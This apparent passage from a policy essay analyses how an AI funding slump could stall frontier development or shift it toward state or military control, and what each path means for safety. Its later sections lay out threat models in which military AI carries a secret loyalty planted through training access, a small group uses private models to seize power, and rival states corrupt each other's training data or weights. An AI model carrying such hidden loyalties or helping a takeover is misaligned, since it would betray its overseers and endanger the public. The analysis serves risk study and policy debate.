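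Large companies have also absorbed developers, sometimes without buying them. In 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired most of its staff. In February 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX bought his AI company xAI. SpaceX is a major military and space contractor, so such consolidation can bring a frontier developer closer to the state without officials arranging it.

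Chip suppliers also have money. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October, more than twice what the Pentagon requested for AI and autonomous systems for all of fiscal 2026. Nvidia could instead use part of that money to support its customers, although the slump that made them need help would also shrink its profits.

The Gulf states' sovereign funds depend less on US consumer spending. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic. Gulf funds bought into Western banks during the last financial crisis, but Abu Dhabi's largest fund lost heavily on the $7.5 billion it agreed to put into Citigroup in November 2007. That loss might make such funds more careful next time. A global contraction would also lower oil prices, and Gulf governments might need the money at home.

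The US government could block some of these deals. After Global Crossing went bankrupt, a Hong Kong company planned to join the Singaporean buyer in the purchase but withdrew during a US security review. Frontier models and data centres would probably face closer scrutiny than Global Crossing's undersea cables did.

### Which buyers are likely to step in?

In a slump like those of 2001 or 2009, companies would most likely consolidate. The hyperscalers would still have large incomes, and weakened developers would be cheaper to buy. The government would probably offer contracts and some help with chips or electricity, but it would have little reason to fund developers that private buyers could rescue.

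State funding becomes more likely if hyperscalers also run short of money, or if officials believe a rival country is about to overtake their own. Guarantees and share purchases would probably come before nationalisation, because they cost less at first and leave experienced managers in charge. A government that paid for most of a developer's computing could impose the kind of terms that Anthropic was able to refuse in 2026. A war would make governments more likely to compel companies, since officials could justify putting military orders first and courts might be less willing to intervene.

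Public money isn't guaranteed in a recession, because tax revenue falls while spending on unemployment and other support rises. The US deficit grew from about 1% of GDP in 2007 to almost 10% in 2009. It was already about 6% in 2025, so the government would enter the next recession with less room to borrow. Even modest budget pressure can stop a computing project. In 2024 the British government cancelled an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh to save money, then revived it a year later.

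If interest rates rose during a contraction and no military rival seemed close, governments might leave AI to the market just as investors were pulling out. In the US, AI development would then be more likely to stall than to continue on public money. China's government would probably keep paying, because it regards foreign control of advanced chips as a security problem whether or not the economy is growing.

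## What a stall would mean for safety

A stall would give people more time to prepare before AI becomes more capable. AI safety is the work of preventing AI from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. It includes alignment, which means making models pursue the goals their developers intend. The extra time would mainly help if safety work continued while the rest of AI development slowed, and companies' past behaviour gives some reason to doubt that it would.

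### What extra time is worth

If new models arrived less often, alignment researchers could study each one for longer, and evaluators could test more thoroughly for dangerous abilities. Legislators would also benefit, because a law that takes three years to pass can be out of date by the time it takes effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the leading developers' software in only four years. Employers and schools would also have longer to adjust to the models they already have.

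The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the value of this time. The danger of a catastrophe in a given month is

λ = (h + kv)e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having the current models in use, v is the speed at which developers advance, k is the danger that each step forward adds, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A stall lowers v but leaves h as it was. Only a larger S makes the existing models less dangerous.

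Gan assumes that developers normally use 5% of their computing for safety research, and that half of what they learn needs no dedicated computing. The rate of learning comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that good regulation could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. The table applies Gan's equations to one year of research.

| Share of computing used for safety | Danger of the same model a year later |
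|---|---|
| None | 60% of the original |
| 1.25% | 46% |
| 5% (normal) | 36% |
| 25% | 19% |
| 55% (all capability research stops) | 11% |

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces danger, so these numbers only illustrate how much it matters how the time is used. The first row is probably too optimistic for a company that dismisses its safety researchers as well as taking away their chips.

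If safety research achieved nothing, a slowdown could make things worse, because people would spend longer living with models that were no safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues more generally that once a risky technology exists, standing still isn't safe, and that growth can reduce risk by speeding up solutions and making people more willing to pay for safety. A recession would weaken both effects.

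The value of a stall also depends on its timing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown is most valuable late, when AI is improving itself rapidly, because the danger is greater then and the models are more useful for alignment research. A recession could come at any time, so it might not slow AI when that would help most.

### What happened to safety teams in earlier cutbacks

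In late 2022 and early 2023, when share prices had fallen and growth had slowed, technology companies cut several teams that worked on responsible AI. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. According to the newsletter Platformer, Microsoft reduced the team to about seven in October 2022 and closed it the following March, as part of 10,000 job cuts. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Two months later Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, dismissed about half of its staff, including nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team.

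Money wasn't the only reason Microsoft closed its team. The company had recently agreed to invest billions of dollars in OpenAI, and it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. In May 2024, during a boom, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said the team had struggled to get enough.

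These cases are only a rough guide to what AI developers would do now. Most of the teams that closed in 2022 and 2023 worked on problems such as bias and harmful products, not on the risk of losing control of AI. Some safety work also earns money, since business customers want models that follow instructions and resist hackers. A developer short of cash would probably protect that work and cut research that might take years to pay off or would help its competitors just as much.

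### Who pays for independent safety research

Safety researchers outside the companies depend heavily on a few donors. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, calls Coefficient Giving "the biggest funder in the space by far". Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient's AI fund made 189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025, and 75 worth $240.6 million in the part of 2026 that Manifund counted.

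Having several funders doesn't necessarily spread the risk. The research institute FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters. One is Coefficient. Two others distribute money largely from Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. An AI industry group backs a fourth. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so a crash in AI shares would reduce the wealth that pays for much of AI safety.

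Something similar happened in 2022. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value that year, and in November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's charitable Future Fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes, and some of its grantees never received their money. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, paused most new commitments to its work on long-term risks while it decided how much more selective to be. Fraud at FTX makes this an unusual case. Coefficient's AI grants have since recovered, but a researcher whose salary runs out in six months can't always wait for that to happen.

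A slump would also make safety research cheaper. If a nonprofit's budget fell by 30% and the price of computing halved, it could rent 40% more computing. It might also find it easier to hire researchers who had lost their jobs at AI companies. Protecting the field would cost very little by the industry's standards, because Coefficient's AI grants for all of 2025 equal about four hours of the capital spending that the four hyperscalers plan for 2026. Governments could easily replace those grants, but nobody has promised to.

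### Pressure to release models

With less money available, developers might feel less pressure to release models quickly. A company has less reason to hurry if its rivals have postponed their models and customers aren't buying. If several developers failed, the remaining ones would also have fewer competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) concludes that market structure and resource constraints affect how developers divide their effort between speed and safety.

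A developer close to bankruptcy may take more risks, however, because it has less to lose. Suppose that releasing a model before testing is complete would earn $1 billion, with a 5% chance of an accident that causes $40 billion of damage. A company worth $100 billion would lose $2 billion on average, so it should wait. A company worth $5 billion can't lose more than $5 billion, so its expected loss is only $250 million, and an early release looks profitable. The public would bear the rest of the damage.

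A slump could also weaken one of the pressures on companies to be careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in adopting the same practices. Researchers with fewer job offers would have less of this influence.

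### How a compute overhang forms

Even if a stall went well, it might end with a sudden jump in capability. This could happen through a compute overhang, in which computing power or better methods build up unused. Suppose developers put off all large training runs during a two-year slump:

1. Researchers keep improving their methods through small experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a central estimate of a threefold improvement per year for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If the rate of improvement halves, methods still become three times as good over two years.
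2. Chips improve too. At the current rate, a dollar buys about 2.2 times as much computing after two years.
3. The economy recovers, and developers start large training runs again. If they have the same budget as before the slump, their next models use 6.7 times as much effective computing as their last ones. If their budget returns to where it would have been without a slump, the figure is 19 times.

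Effective computing would normally grow about 7.5-fold a year, or 56-fold over two years. A 19-fold increase therefore leaves developers behind where they would have been, but it gives them about 17 months of normal progress in a single step. Safety researchers would have no chance to study the models that would have come in between.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* separates two claims that people often confuse: that an overhang makes a pause less helpful than it first appears, and that it makes a pause harmful. The example supports the first claim. The second also requires the sudden jump to be more dangerous than the larger but steadier progress it replaced.

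A stall would not necessarily make AI safer. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of rapid AI progress reduces the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety, provided that computing power keeps growing during the pause. Developers then move through the dangerous capability levels faster and spend less time at each. But this result assumes that moving twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, catching up could increase the risk.

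### Objections to the overhang argument

Historical examples of an overhang are hard to find. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite return to the old trend.

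Heninger suggests that overhangs are rare partly because a pause drives away investors and skilled staff, and partly because suppliers make less progress without an important customer. The second reason would apply to AI chips because AI data centres are Nvidia's main customers, whereas racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines. Better methods might not accumulate either if, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, researchers need computing power for experiments to find them.

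AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that developers learn from each training run, so a very large run would go better if they had recently done one a tenth of the size. A company that skipped two years of large runs couldn't simply buy the missing experience.

Other critics disagree that developers should move quickly now to avoid an overhang later. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that rushing wouldn't guarantee gradual progress, because an AI that needed much of the world's computing power to run might discover methods that let thousands of smarter AIs run on the same chips. The supplement also notes that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then rushed to build far more computing hardware.

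### When a recession would create an overhang

An agreed pause is more likely than a recession to leave a large amount of computing power ready for use. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that computing power doubles every six months during a pause because companies keep buying chips to serve customers, so there is 16 times as much after two years. If AI spending halves instead, computing power only doubles over two years in the stock model.

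A recession would instead hold back investment. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats unused investment as a kind of overhang separate from those created by better hardware or software. If AI spending halved for two years and then immediately returned to its old path, the world's stock of AI computing would grow 5.4-fold in the following year, more than twice the normal rate.

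Chipmakers probably couldn't support such a fast recovery, because they would have to supply 14 times as much new computing as the year before. After a short slump, they could supply some of that from idle fabs. After a long one, they would first have to build new fabs, which takes years.

The danger is therefore greatest after a short, deep slump in which researchers keep their jobs, developers postpone large training runs and investors return suddenly. If developers kept training somewhat smaller models throughout, they would use better methods as they found them, and capabilities would jump less when large runs resumed.

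### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's recent decision to delay training suggests how little one company can do alone. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which gives the main purpose as improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. No security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

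The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how much Anthropic's delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of two to three days, though the forecasters think the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying only pretraining, so its researchers can keep running experiments and then start the training run with better methods.

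Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland predicts that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. This shorter wait has more effect because it applies to every new model and so slows how quickly each one can help build the next. A 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for legislation, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

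Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may well lose a good part of its lead, even though the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

An industry-wide slump would have a much larger effect than Anthropic's six-week delay. A five-year contraction would delay progress by perhaps two or three years. Anthropic still has its chips and researchers, and its competitors are still training models. In a slump, most developers would have fewer new chips for both experiments and large training runs, and no US rival could easily take advantage of another's delay. But Anthropic chose to spend its six weeks on security and alignment, while a company in a slump might spend that time looking for money.

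Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and would probably require an agreement with China. If so, even a recession that stalled AI for several years would provide only part of the time needed. Amodei believes that developers can make the risk very small with the right choices, and that stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable.

### A stall compared with a chosen slowdown

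| | Recession | One developer's delay | Agreed slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who slows | Developers that run short of money | The developer that chooses to | Everyone the agreement covers |
| Can outsiders check? | They can see spending, but not most research | Only with access to the company | Yes, with inspections |
| When it ends | When customers and investors return | When the developer decides | On agreed terms |
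| Use of the time | Whatever companies can afford | The developer's choice | Safety work can be compulsory |

In a recession, a careful developer with little cash would have to slow down, while a reckless one with rich owners could continue. China's government might also keep paying for AI during a slump in the US. In Gan's example, a country six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It takes that long because, at first, about four-fifths of the country's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

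Outsiders cannot easily check what a developer does with its time. After Anthropic's announcement, a reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and needed its chips for later stages anyway. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators, who may be able to tell, access similar to that of its own staff. In a recession, company accounts would show how much developers had cut spending on chips, but not whether they had also cut safety research.

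An agreement can include rules about how developers use their computing. The AI Futures Project suggests that US developers could be required to use at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish their safety research, so they would gain little by passing off other work as safety research. Under the group's plan for a pause by the US and China, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

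Such agreements may not last. As computing power grows, a country that cheats can pull ahead more quickly, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, both countries have good reason to cooperate for 18.9 months. This period grows to 25.5 months if both do verified safety research, and to 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. A recession would lengthen the period by slowing the growth of computing power, so it could be a good time to negotiate.

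Governments could also prepare for the recovery. AI Impacts recommends deciding in advance what will follow a limit on training, such as safety audits or a ceiling that rises gradually. A government could do the same in a slump by limiting how much larger each new training run may be than the last. Developers would have less reason to oppose the limit while they couldn't afford to exceed it.

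## What state or military concentration would mean for safety

If public money replaced private money in a slump, frontier AI would keep advancing, but governments would have much more control over it. A government could merge its country's leading developers into one national project. It could instead leave them independent and become their most important customer, mainly for military and intelligence work. Or the US and China could each build a state project and race the other. Most published debate is about a single national project.

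### Fewer developers in the race

Private developers have a reason to hurry, because the first company with a better model tends to win customers. A national project would have no domestic rival, so its managers could spend longer on safety testing. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh this argument in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

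Fewer projects might also mean fewer chances of a disaster. If each of n projects has a probability p of losing control of its AI, and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10% and failures are independent, five projects carry a combined risk of 41%. Merging them would then be safer even if the merged project were three or four times as risky as each of the originals. But developers use similar methods and probably share many of the same flaws. If all five projects always failed together, they would be no more dangerous than one, and a merger that raised the risk at all would make things worse.

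Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would reduce racing much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also gives companies a reason to publish safety research and look for faults in each other's models.

The effect on China could matter more. Suppose the US would reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and China in 30. The US could then safely pause for six months. If a merger pooled American chips and cut the US time to 20 months, the US could pause for ten. But if China responded with its own national project and reached that level in 25 months, the US could pause for only five. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project.

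A slump might reduce the number of developers even if no government planned it. Hadshar and Davidson point out that there is room for a second project if revenue is more than double the cost of training. Suppose it costs $30 billion a year to stay at the frontier and AI customers spend $120 billion. That spending could support four developers. If it fell by half, it could support two, and if it fell by three-quarters, it could support only one.

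### Protecting model weights

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could use the government's best protection. However, Forethought notes that the project would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. A government could instead help several companies protect their models, or require them to meet a high security standard.

State secrecy has a mixed record. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed designs from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb in August 1949. The CIA had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A month later, criminals or state hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

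Neither case shows that a company would have done better against the same opponents. But stolen model weights are more immediately useful than what Fuchs gave the Soviet Union, which still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone with stolen weights can run the model on any suitable accelerators.

### The power to stop and to negotiate

Anthropic's six-week delay holds back only one company, but a president in charge of all American frontier AI could stop all of it with one order. President Kennedy set a precedent in 1962, when he ordered the military to fit locks to the nuclear weapons it kept in Europe so that nobody could use them without a code.

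The same authority can keep a project going after its original purpose has gone. The US started the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany wasn't close to building one, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. Hadshar and Davidson similarly argue that if the US set up an AI project to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment might be politically harder, even with a longer lead.

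Governments that own a technology can also promise each other to limit it. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 without a treaty, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. In 1963 the three countries banned all tests except underground ones, which they left out largely because they couldn't agree on inspections.

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a dangerous AI model or answering customers' questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the US and China limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. State ownership would reduce the number of organisations to inspect, but inspections would be harder if the chips were on military bases.

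Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests that several countries could develop AGI together. It argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly while preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Countries outside the project would also gain, so they would have less reason to steal its model weights or race against it.

### Accidents behind closed doors

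On 24 January 1961, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. In a 1969 memo, Parker Jones of Sandia, the laboratory responsible for weapon safety, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The public couldn't read his memo until 2013.

Engineers learned from such accidents despite the secrecy. In 1968 the Pentagon set a target for new weapons of no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in any accident, and no American weapon has ever had one. But applying the lessons took a long time. In 1974 a Sandia vice-president, Glenn Fowler, warned officials that older weapons on bombers might not be safe in a fire. The Air Force kept one of the missiles that worried Sandia on alert aircraft until 1990, when members of Congress and outside scientists were also asking questions.

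Engineers working in secret would have less time to find faults in AI than in nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon is in storage nearly all the time, while an AI model may work every day in thousands of copies that share any fault. But people can observe and correct many small AI failures before a large one, and this advantage is greater if outsiders are allowed to see those failures.

### Safeguards written for companies

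New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act also has rules for the most capable general models. Outside testing at Anthropic and OpenAI depends on agreements. Six METR employees now have staff-like access at Anthropic, which can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November 2026. It can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

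| Safeguard | If revenue collapses | If the work is classified |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Stops applying below $500 million a year | Companies can't publish the details; New York has little power over a federal laboratory |
| EU AI Act | Still applies, but the maximum fine falls with revenue | Excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Outside evaluators | Companies could end or reduce access | Evaluators would need security clearance and couldn't publish freely |

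A slump alone is unlikely to exempt today's leading developers from the RAISE Act, because Anthropic's revenue would have to fall by almost 99%. Government laboratories are a bigger gap in the Act's coverage, since they earn no revenue. In the EU, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's maximum fine is now about $1.3 billion, and it would be about $130 million if revenue fell by 90%.

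The EU AI Act's military exclusion depends on how a system is used, regardless of who makes it. If a developer sold the same model to an army and to European businesses, the Act would still cover the civilian product, but it would not cover a version built only for the army.

Government testers could fill some of the gap. In 2024 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons began testing Claude in a classified setting, where agency staff could ask about weapon designs that civilian evaluators aren't allowed to see. But the tester and the customer would answer to the same president. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it promoted nuclear power while regulating it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its safety work to a separate regulator.

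### Weapons and surveillance

A government that pays for AI will want to use it, and may put it into weapons before it is reliable. Armed forces are sometimes slow to adopt new technology, as when the Pentagon's own weapons managers avoided the VHSIC chips, but they would probably be less patient during a war.

Keeping a person in charge doesn't always prevent mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that its crews were trained to trust the software. More capable AI would make fewer errors, but its operators might check it less.

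A state can use a secret programme against its own citizens, as the United States has done with signals intelligence, the interception of communications. From 1945 to 1975, the NSA and its predecessors collected copies of international telegrams from three American companies without warrants. Senate investigators exposed the programme, known as SHAMROCK, and Congress passed a law on intelligence surveillance in 1978. After 2001 the NSA secretly collected Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, and an official oversight board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

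Oversight worked in both cases, but only after public exposure. The telegraph companies were private businesses too, so private ownership alone didn't protect their customers. By the end of SHAMROCK, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month, and the number of analysts limited how much they could read. An agency with enough computing power could remove that limit by having AI read everything it collected.

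### How a small group could seize power

Coups usually need the cooperation of many people. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders. Within hours, legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI able to replace soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. A head of state could have military AI that obeyed any order. Someone with access to the training process could give a model a secret loyalty that would not show until the model was in use across the armed forces. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a takeover. Davidson discusses the paper with the podcast host Filan (2025) in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

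Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single national project would make secret loyalties harder to detect, because fewer independent experts could expose them. The project could also keep its best models private, since it would have no competitors to keep up with.

Careful design could reduce these dangers. Forethought suggests a central project that does only pretraining and safety testing, then shares models slightly behind its best with several companies that adapt and sell them. The government could also require the leading developer to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. But a government could drop these policies once it had the most powerful AI, whereas companies that compete for customers have to keep selling good models whatever the policy is.

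Private ownership has the same problem if one company gets far enough ahead. Its executives, whom voters can't remove, could also build a secret loyalty into its models. Government oversight of private developers might therefore make a coup less likely, as long as the government doesn't also own the models.

The most direct defence is to train military AI to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers must. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how hard it could be to agree on this, because the appeals court treated Claude's built-in restrictions as a security risk. Commanders might tolerate a much narrower rule, such as one requiring the AI to refuse to use force against the legislature or the courts, since it would rarely interfere with ordinary work.

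### Rival states and sabotage

A national project would also alarm other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the project succeeded, China would be at America's mercy, and if the US lost control of the AI, China might not survive either. China would therefore have good reason to stop the project, and could locate it by satellite.

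Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would begin by spying on its rival's project, then secretly corrupt the project's training data or weights. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars. Each state knows the other can sabotage its project, so neither tries for a monopoly.

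Nuclear deterrence is simpler than deterrence over AI, because a state needs to retaliate only after an attack that it can hardly miss. With AI, it has to decide whether a rival's training run is dangerous before the run finishes, so it could attack by mistake or act too late. Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon had more than before.

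Hendrycks and colleagues want states to accept inspections so they can tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Consumer demand gives data centres some protection from attack, because attacking one that serves millions of households would obviously harm civilians and perhaps the attacker's own trade. If a slump in that demand left the data centre with only a military customer, a rival would have less reason to spare it.

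The rivalry could also make leaders accept far more danger than they otherwise would. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton would go ahead with the first atomic test only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million. They fear that officials racing a rival could tolerate a risk of losing control of AI above 10%, which is more than 30,000 times as high. Compton and his colleagues also made their decision in secret, so a small group deciding in secret can have a low tolerance for risk, but this is less likely if its members believe that the alternative is defeat.

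### What the US and China have put in writing

Governments have so far agreed to very few limits on state AI projects. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country was about to hand that decision to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

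*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue under President Trump in September 2026, while Trump was rejecting AI guardrails in public. After Xi's visit to Washington, China published a list of results that includes a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents (full text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes this as speeding up existing work.

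Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hold back innovation.

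US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim the next day in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would leave out most drone strikes and nearly all intelligence work. China's account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

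Even the broader version would control only how armies use AI. It wouldn't limit how capable a state project could make its models, or require anyone to test them. The incident channel may be more useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and they didn't have to agree on whose weapons were acceptable to do so.

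### Comparing the three outcomes

Rival state projects look like the most dangerous outcome. Neither government could safely stop unless the other stopped too, both would hide their accidents, and customers and courts would have little influence over either. A slump might slow the race, but governments that saw AI as a matter of survival would be the last to cut their budgets.

A single American project could be safer than that if China couldn't respond in kind. Hadshar and Davidson accept that China might be unable to if it lacked enough computing power, and SMIC's difficulties without EUV machines give this some support. They still think, very tentatively, that a merger would do more harm than good because of the danger of a coup. Their view depends partly on putting the risk from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who put it at 50%, and thought one project could pause for longer, could reasonably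 favor a merger.

Private developers with military customers carry the smallest risk of a sudden disaster, as long as there are several of them and they have other income. This arrangement is also the most likely form of state influence in an ordinary slump. The danger grows as developers rely more on government money, but Congress could set minimum terms for all military AI contracts. It could require developers to give cleared, independent evaluators the same access to military versions of a model as METR now has at Anthropic, and to report serious incidents to Congress when they can't report them to the public.
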